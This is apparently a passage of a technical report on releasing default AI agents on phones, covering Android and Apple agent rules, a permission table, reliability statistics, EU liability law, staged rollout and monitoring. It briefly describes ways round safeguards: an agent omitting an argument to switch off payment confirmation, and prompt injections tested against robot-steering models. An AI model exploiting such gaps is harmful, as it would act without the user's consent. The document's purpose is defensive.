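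Letting the model decide for itself is no safer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Gemma that was free to abstain usually did so only when its confidence fell below about 39%. It therefore answered many questions it was more likely to get wrong than right. Low confidence also doesn't mean a larger model will do better, as *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) points out.

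None of these studies tested tool calls. Until someone does, it is safer to base handovers on the type of job, as Kasnesis and colleagues did. The harness already distinguishes requests for a label from requests for a plan, so this method doesn't rely on the model to recognise its own mistakes. Low confidence can still be an extra reason to stop, but an action that needs confirmation should still need it however high the confidence is.

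### What Android and Apple require

Android's strictest rules concern which agents may act. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app's own agent can call the functions that the app offers, but calling those of other apps requires a permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. From 28 January 2026, Google's *Preview* of its Play Store policies bars apps that plan and carry out actions autonomously from using the Accessibility API, which lets software read and control the screen. Developers therefore can't avoid the permission requirement by having their agents operate other apps through that API.

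The rules on what an app may offer are less strict. Google's *Add the AppFunctions API to your app* recommends offering only "safe, non-destructive tasks", with access to only the data the request needs. It also warns that an agent may process the user's request on a server. Yet Google's *AEP guideline*, for an early-access programme, lists purchasing support and locking doors among its example uses. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has announced mandatory confirmation for purchases and other sensitive actions.

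An agent could disable a safeguard by leaving out an optional argument, because Android then ignores the default value in the app's code and passes null, zero, false or an empty list. For example, if a payment function has an argument `ask_first` that defaults to true, an agent that omits it will switch the confirmation off. The app should always ask for confirmation before a payment, whatever arguments the agent passes.

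An assistant may still be able to use a function that an app doesn't offer it. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes Computer Control, an upcoming feature that will let the phone's preloaded assistant operate an app's screen without any change to the app. Apps will therefore still need their own confirmation screens for destructive actions.

Apple builds more of the checks into the system. Apps offer actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents, often by adopting one of Apple's standard descriptions of an action, such as deleting photos. According to the *Secure your app* talk, each description includes information about side effects. The system uses this and the current situation to judge the risk, and asks the user to confirm if it seems high. Each description also sets whether the phone must be unlocked. Developers can make that rule stricter,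 but an app that weakens it won't build.

Developers can't rely on the automatic confirmation alone. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer says only that Siri "may" confirm actions with side effects. Apple's documentation for *requestConfirmation()* tells developers to call it before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". Apple's *App Intents updates* lists two more tools from June 2026. Developers can mark items as shared, so that the system asks for confirmation before a destructive change to them, and can make an action undoable.

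Developers who build their own agents on Apple's on-device model can have the framework run a check before every tool call. If the check raises an error, the tool does not run. This check is a good place for the rules in the next table.

### A permission table for a default phone agent

These defaults suit an agent that many people will use without changing its settings. They are a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested them together.

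| Action | Class | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Find an event, contact or note | Reading | Allow when the phone is unlocked |
| Read bank transactions or private messages | Reading | Allow only if the user asked for that data; keep it on the device |
| Set an alarm or timer | Reversible | Allow; take any label from the user's own words |
| Create or move an event with no other attendees | Reversible | Allow, with undo |
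| Move files or photos to the bin | Reversible | Allow for one item, with undo; preview and confirm for several |
| Move an event with other attendees | Communication | Preview who will receive a notice, then confirm |
| Message one known contact | Communication | Preview the recipient and full text, then confirm |
| Message a group or a new address, or post publicly | Communication | Prepare a draft; the user sends it from the app |
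| Hand a task to a larger model | Communication | Show what data will leave the phone, then confirm |
| Pay or buy | Costly | Prepare the order; the user pays in the app |
| Delete permanently, unlock a door or change security settings | Irreversible or costly | No access |

A developer who wants the agent to make payments should require an unlocked phone, a preview, a confirmation and a daily cap. The developer must decide separately how reliable the agent has to be before it gets such access.

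With these rules, the request "move my 3 pm meeting to Friday and tell Ana" interrupts the user only once. The agent looks up the event and the contact without asking. The harness then shows both changes on one screen: "Budget review moves from Tuesday 8 December to Friday 11 December at 3 pm. All attendees will receive a notice. Ana Costa will also receive this message", followed by the text of the message. The harness uses the tool calls to write everything on the screen except that message, so the user can spot a wrong date or the wrong Ana before anyone else sees it. If the user rejects the message but accepts the move, the harness runs only `move_event` and reports that it did not send the message.

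## Setting the minimum reliability for release

The permission table limits how much harm a wrong call can do, but the developer still has to decide how often the agent may be wrong. Setting this limit before testing is best, because developers can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

### How errors compound over a task

If a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the steps are independent, the success rate for *n* steps is p^n, where *p* is the success rate per step.

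| Success per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time. At 95%, they do so only 60% of the time.

The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent can often recover from an error it sees, as the Gemma agents did in the telecom tests, so the formula can underestimate its success rate. The formula can also overestimate that rate, because small models do much worse on calls that depend on earlier results than on the isolated calls in many tests. The formula shows how strict a target is, but the developer still has to measure success on whole tasks.

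### Succeeding every time

Someone who makes the same request every week wants it to work every week. Pass^k measures this as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. For a task with success rate *p*, it equals p^k. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task succeeds in all eight of eight attempts 43% of the time.

The developer doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass^k from repeated trials. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimate for an agent that succeeds in *c* of *n* trials:

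pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*, so the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain no failure. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 34.7%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 43.0%, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average because a lucky set of trials raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

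*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and used the shortcut to calculate pass^20. It gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. Even with the shortcut, the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached only 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 10.9%, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will keep succeeding.

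The number of trials per task limits the *k* in pass^*k*. *WRIT* (2026), which trains agents of 4 to 14 billion parameters, runs each task four times and reports pass^4. A developer who wants pass^8 needs at least eight trials per task, and preferably more.

### Where independence fails

Tasks differ in difficulty, so the developer has to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds 80% of the time on another. Its average success rate is 90%, and its average pass^8 is 58%, whereas raising 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 19.3% of individual repeats passed, and all five repeats passed in 13.8% of sequences of five. If every task had been equally hard, only about 0.03% of sequences would have passed.

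If the phone uses greedy decoding, twenty identical trials provide no more information than one. The developer has to vary the details that differ in real use, such as the wording, the names, the dates and the other events in the calendar. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 large models and found that most handled faulty tools well, but many remained sensitive to how a request was worded.

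Repeated trials also can't replace a wide range of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show this with a formula for the uncertainty of an average success rate:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / trials per task) / number of tasks

Running more trials per task reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from variation within a task. In a simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 trials each gave an average of 48.3%. Counting all 400 trials as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

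This arithmetic doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. If one injected sentence in 10,000 works, an attacker will send that sentence to everyone.

### From one phone to 50 million

An error rate that looks tiny in a test can still harm many people. If 50 million devices each carry out four actions a day, for a total of 200 million, one harmful error in every 10,000 actions means 20,000 harmful errors a day. Each user has 1,460 actions a year, so if the errors are spread evenly, about one user in seven would suffer at least one in that time.

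The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over the year, because every phone with the same build and software makes the same mistake on the same input. An agent that mishandles the spring clock change could make most of the year's 7.3 million errors in one weekend. The yearly average would hide this, so the test set should include the dates and events that affect everyone at once.

### How many trials a claim needs

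Suppose an agent makes no harmful errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *r*, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: no failures in *n* trials means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. To show a rate of at most one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. Each failure raises the requirement:

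| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

To have a good chance of passing a test of 30,000 trials with no errors, an agent must have an error rate well below the limit of one in 10,000. If its true error rate is one in 100,000, it passes about 74% of the time. At one in 20,000, half the limit, it passes only 22% of the time.

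One phone could run 30,000 trials in about ten days at 30 seconds each, but writing 30,000 different requests is harder. If a program fills 300 templates with different names and dates, and all the requests from one template tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

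Testing an attack only a few times can give badly misleading results. In *RIPA* (June 2026), Dorzhiev tested whether five language models steering a simulated robot would obey an attacker's text. With five runs per attack, every model looked either wholly safe or wholly vulnerable. With 100 runs, one of the attacks that had seemed to work every time succeeded in only 61% (95% interval 51% to 71%). An attack with that success rate has about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs. In another 15% of the 100 runs, the model's server was too slow to reply. Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks, so the true rate may be higher. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, which is enough to distinguish 61% from 100%, but 100 runs without a successful attack would show only that the success rate is below 3%.

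### Three standards for release

A developer could require the agent to do no worse than what it replaces. This works well when the agent replaces an older assistant, because both can attempt the same requests. If each makes one harmful error in 2,000 requests, the developer must test each on about 51,000 requests for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new assistant's harmful error rate is less than twice the old one's. The standard works less well when the agent takes over a task people did by hand, because the developer is unlikely to know how often they made the same mistakes, such as messaging the wrong person. It can also permit more harm than before if the agent makes messaging so easy that people send three times as many messages, since the same error rate then produces three times as many misdirected messages.

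A fixed ceiling on harm for each class of action needs no comparison. The developer decides how often a user may suffer a certain harm and works out the permitted rate per action. For someone who sends a message through the agent every second day, a ceiling of one in 10,000 means one wrong message in about 55 years. The developer can test the ceiling with the rule of three. Because each class has its own ceiling, a thousand correct alarms can't offset one wrong payment. But someone has to choose the number, because no test can show that one wrong message in 55 years is acceptable and one in 20 years is not. An agent that refuses every request also meets every ceiling, so the developer has to set a minimum completion rate as well.

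Under disclosure with opt-in, the developer publishes the agent's error rates, and the agent stays off until the user switches it on. Some people would accept an imperfect agent, for example because they find a touchscreen hard to use. But their consent doesn't cover other people affected by the errors, such as Ana Lim when she receives a message meant for Ana Costa. Participants in Yan's study also struggled to judge an agent's actions even one at a time, so an error rate that users read once during set-up is unlikely to protect them much.

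The ceiling is the best main condition because the developer can test it before anyone is at risk, and it also protects people who never agreed to use the agent. Comparing the agent with the assistant already on the phone is still useful, because replacing that assistant with an agent that makes more harmful errors would leave users worse off, even if the agent meets its ceilings. Opt-in is a good way to choose who receives the agent first, but it does not justify releasing an agent that exceeds its ceiling.

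### What being the default changes

People who switch an agent on usually know that they have one. An agent that is on by default also reaches children, people who never read the set-up screens and people who think they are using the old assistant. These users may make the same requests as people who opted in but catch fewer mistakes. Suppose opted-in users approve 20% of the wrong messages they see in a preview, and default users approve 55%. For the same requests, the same model would then send 2.75 times as many wrong messages for default users.

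The developer should not take the harm seen among volunteers as an estimate for all users. It is safer to count the wrong actions the agent proposes and assume that users will catch fewer than half of them.

Being too cautious also does more harm when a feature would be on by default, because withholding it keeps it off millions of phones. The developer can reduce that harm by offering the feature as an option before it is reliable enough to be a default. This makes sense only if the feature's mistakes mainly affect the person who turned it on, as with a wrong alarm, and not other people, as with a private message sent to the wrong person.

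### Thresholds that others have stated

No developer or standards body seems to have published a numerical limit on how often a phone agent may make a harmful error. In the guidance described earlier, Google and Apple ask developers to test and to confirm risky actions, but they don't give a minimum success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues come closest to setting a minimum reliability for release. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements where no person reviews the output. They leave the organisation to choose the levels. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

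Rabanser and colleagues also show why a single reliability score makes a poor threshold. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails, so a developer who sets a minimum for consistency also needs one for success. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

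For comparison, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Aviation ties the permitted error rate to the severity of the harm, and a phone developer can do the same by setting a rate for each class of action. Wrong calendar entries, for example, don't need to be nearly as rare as catastrophic errors in aviation.

### Legal duties in December 2026

European law sets no error rate for phone agents, but it does affect who pays for their mistakes. The main new rules are in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*,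 reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for the harm a defective product causes even if it was not at fault, but only for certain kinds of harm. If a defect in a phone agent caused the mistakes below, the rules would probably apply like this:

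| Mistake | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The agent switches off a freezer and the food spoils | Yes, as damage to property |
| It deletes private photos that have no backup | Yes, as destruction of data |
| It deletes files that the user also needs for work | No, because the data has a professional use |
| It pays €40 to the wrong person | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It sends a private message to Ana Lim | No, because a breach of privacy is not enough on its own |

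Other laws, such as contract and data protection law, may still apply to the last three. For payments, much depends on the contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "the public at large is entitled to expect". Courts must consider foreseeable use, including lapses of concentration, which could well cover a user who approves a preview without reading it. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person. An opt-in screen that states the error rate would therefore not protect the developer by itself. A record of 30,000 clean trials would not either, since a court could still decide that the public expects an agent never to delete family photos without asking.

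A company that puts its name on an agent counts as its manufacturer, and it can be liable for a defective component, such as a model from another company. If the agent includes free, open-source software that someone supplied non-commercially, the company can be liable for defects in that software even though the supplier is not. This matters to developers who ship an open model.

The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But the court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence it was required to disclose, or if a defect is likely but the case is too complex for the injured person to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption, so it needs good records of its tests. It should keep them for at least ten years after the product reaches the market, because people can usually bring claims for that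 long.

Under these rules, a manufacturer that can still update its product cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arrived with a later update or came from the lack of an update needed for safety. An update that greatly changes what a product does and adds a new risk can count as a new product. For example, an update that gives an older phone an agent that can unlock doors might qualify.

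The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, currently requires less of a typical phone agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses such as sorting job applications and credit scoring as high-risk, and managing a personal calendar does not resemble these. The high-risk rules won't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Some duties already apply, including one for providers of systems that generate text, who must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The deadline for older systems passed on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A developer whose agent writes messages should take legal advice on whether this duty applies.

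Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products, including apps, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A prompt injection that works against a default agent might trigger this duty, so the developer should decide in advance who would send the warning.

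The law may change again. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over bringing such rules back.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer wants to make an agent the default on 50 million phones. The agent uses a 3-billion-parameter model quantised to 4 bits, with greedy decoding. The developer expects each user to request an average of four actions a day: two lookups, 1.5 reversible changes and 0.5 messages. The ceilings below are proposals, and the test results are invented.

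| Class | Harm that counts | Proposed ceiling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent gives a wrong answer as fact | 1 in 100 | About one per user every 50 days; most cost only time, and the user can check |
| Reversible change | The agent changes the wrong thing | 1 in 1,000 | About one per user every two years; undo repairs most, but not a missed alarm |
| Communication | A wrong message or notice goes out | 1 in 10,000 | Already 2,500 a day across all phones, and nobody can take them back |
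| Irreversible or costly | A wrong payment, deletion or unlocked door | 1 in 1,000,000 | With one payment per user per week, about seven wrong payments a day |

A wrong message goes out only if the user approves it. To be cautious, the developer assumes that users approve 55% of wrong messages, the rate that Hossain and colleagues found for prompts with only a short description. The agent may then propose a wrong message at most once in 5,500 attempts. On this assumption, the confirmation screen less than doubles the error rate the developer can accept from the model.

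The developer also requires the agent to complete at least 90% of everyday requests and reach a pass^8 of at least 70%, to rule out an agent that is safe only because it does little. With a pass^8 below 70%, more than three in ten users who made the same request weekly would meet a failure within two months. The test uses 200 requests in ten wordings each, because identical repeats would add no information. The agent succeeds with all ten wordings of 140 requests, nine wordings of 30, eight wordings of 20 and five wordings of the remaining 10. Its overall success rate is 94% and its pass^8 is 73%, so it meets both requirements.

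The developer then tests each class with the harness that will ship, checks the final state of the apps and calculates the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

| Test | Trials | Harmful errors | Upper limit | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 2,000 | 9 | 1 in 127 | 1 in 100 | Pass |
| Reversible changes | 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,092 | 1 in 1,000 | Pass |
| Proposed messages to one contact | 30,000 | 3 | 1 in 3,869 | 1 in 5,500 | Fail |
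| Payments | 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Fail |

Lookups meet their reliability requirement despite nine errors, but payments don't meet theirs even with no errors in 30,000 trials. A wrong payment does far more harm, so it must be much rarer, and showing that it is rare enough would take 100 times as many error-free trials.

The result for messages is less clear. The agent made three errors in 30,000 proposals. That rate of one in 10,000 is better than the ceiling, but an agent that is worse than the ceiling could easily produce the same result. In all three errors, two contacts had the same first name and the agent picked the wrong one. The developer changes the harness so that the user has to choose whenever a name matches two contacts, then tests again with 30,000 new requests and finds no errors.

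The second test gave the agent another chance to pass by luck. To allow for two attempts, the developer uses 97.5% confidence instead of 95%, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 8,100. That is still below the ceiling, so the developer can release messaging to one known contact, with a preview.

The release then looks like this:

- **On by default:** lookups, alarms, private events with undo, and messages to one known contact after a preview.
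- **On by default, without tools:** summaries of emails and web pages, because no measured error rate covers an attacker who can choose the text.
- **Prepared by the agent, finished by the user:** group messages and payments.
- **Withheld:** permanent deletion, unlocking doors and changing security settings.

All of this assumes that the build has also passed the paired comparison of its refusals with the original's. Good results with alarms and messages would not make up for failing that comparison.

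### Releasing in stages

Tests before release can't include every calendar, contact list and way of phrasing a request. The developer can limit the harm from failures the tests missed by releasing the agent on a few phones first. The table shows how many wrong messages the agent would send each day if its error rate were exactly at the ceiling.

| Stage | Phones | Messages per day | Wrong messages per day |
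|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Random 1% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 25 |
| Random 10% | 5 million | 2.5 million | 250 |
| Everyone | 50 million | 25 million | 2,500 |

Volunteers can reveal obvious faults, but only a random sample of users shows how the agent works for people who did not choose to use it. Each stage should include at least one weekend and the end of a month, because the requests and dates the agent handles differ then. Before starting, the developer should write down what would stop the release. The developer should also be able to switch off a single class of action remotely, without waiting for a system update.

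Stages can also supply evidence about actions that the agent can't yet perform. When the agent prepares a payment and the user completes it in the app, the phone can record whether the user corrected the payee or the amount. If the agent prepares one payment a week for each of half a million users, the developer has three million after six weeks, enough to test a ceiling of one error in a million. If the agent made those payments itself at an error rate of one in 10,000, which the earlier test could not rule out, about 300 would be wrong. Recording corrections misses errors that users overlook, so the developer should also check refunds and complaints before giving the agent a payment tool.

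### Monitoring without reading messages

The developer can check whether the agent is working without collecting messages or calendar entries. The phone can count undone actions, corrected previews, rejected confirmations, calls that the harness blocked and similar events, then send only the totals with the class of action and the model and harness versions. Users may undo an action simply because they changed their minds, so the developer should look for changes between versions rather than treat every undo as an error.

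Even such totals can reveal something about a person. One protection is for each phone to give a deliberately unreliable answer. Suppose it reports once a day whether the user undid an action, but reverses the answer a quarter of the time. Nobody can be sure what happened on any one phone, but the developer can still estimate the overall share:

true share ≈ (reported share − 0.25) / 0.5

With 500,000 phones, the estimate is usually within about a quarter of a percentage point of the true value. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of users who undo something, but far too imprecise to detect 25 wrong messages a day, which affect only 0.005% of the phones.

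The developer has to rely on people to report rare and serious errors. The harness can keep a short log on the phone and, when a user reports a problem, show which entries it would send and let the user remove some. Recipients also need a way to report errors, because the person who received the wrong message may be the only one who knows about it. Many people will never report anything, so a lack of complaints is not evidence of a low error rate. If users report one wrong message in 20, the 25 wrong messages a day at the 1% stage produce about nine reports a week.

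### Retesting after a change

Passing results apply only to the model, build and harness that produced them. The developer should decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or further training | All of them |
| New build, runtime or KV cache setting | Paired refusal test, tool-call errors, then the error test for each class |
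| New prompt, chat template, tool list or parser | Tool calls, injection, refusal, then the error test for each class |
| New permissions or confirmation screen | The affected class, including a test with users |
| New phone with the same software | A sample from every class, followed by the full tests if any output differs |

After a small change to the prompt, the developer can run a few hundred requests on both versions and compare the outputs before deciding whether to run another 30,000 trials. If the outputs differ, the developer needs the full test to confirm that a rare error is still rare.

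A higher average is not enough to approve a new version. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 tasks. Some of these falls may be due to chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions task by task to find real ones. McNemar's test shows whether more tasks gained or lost a perfect record. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect smaller changes.

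The success rate is also a poor measure of failed calls during a task, as *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* showed for 4-bit builds. The retest should therefore also compare error rates by type and use the product's own error budget.

When the operating system supplies the model, an update can replace it before the developer has tested the new one. The harness can keep a list of system versions that have passed the developer's tests. On any other version, it can limit the agent to lookups and drafts until the developer has repeated the tests and added that version to the list.
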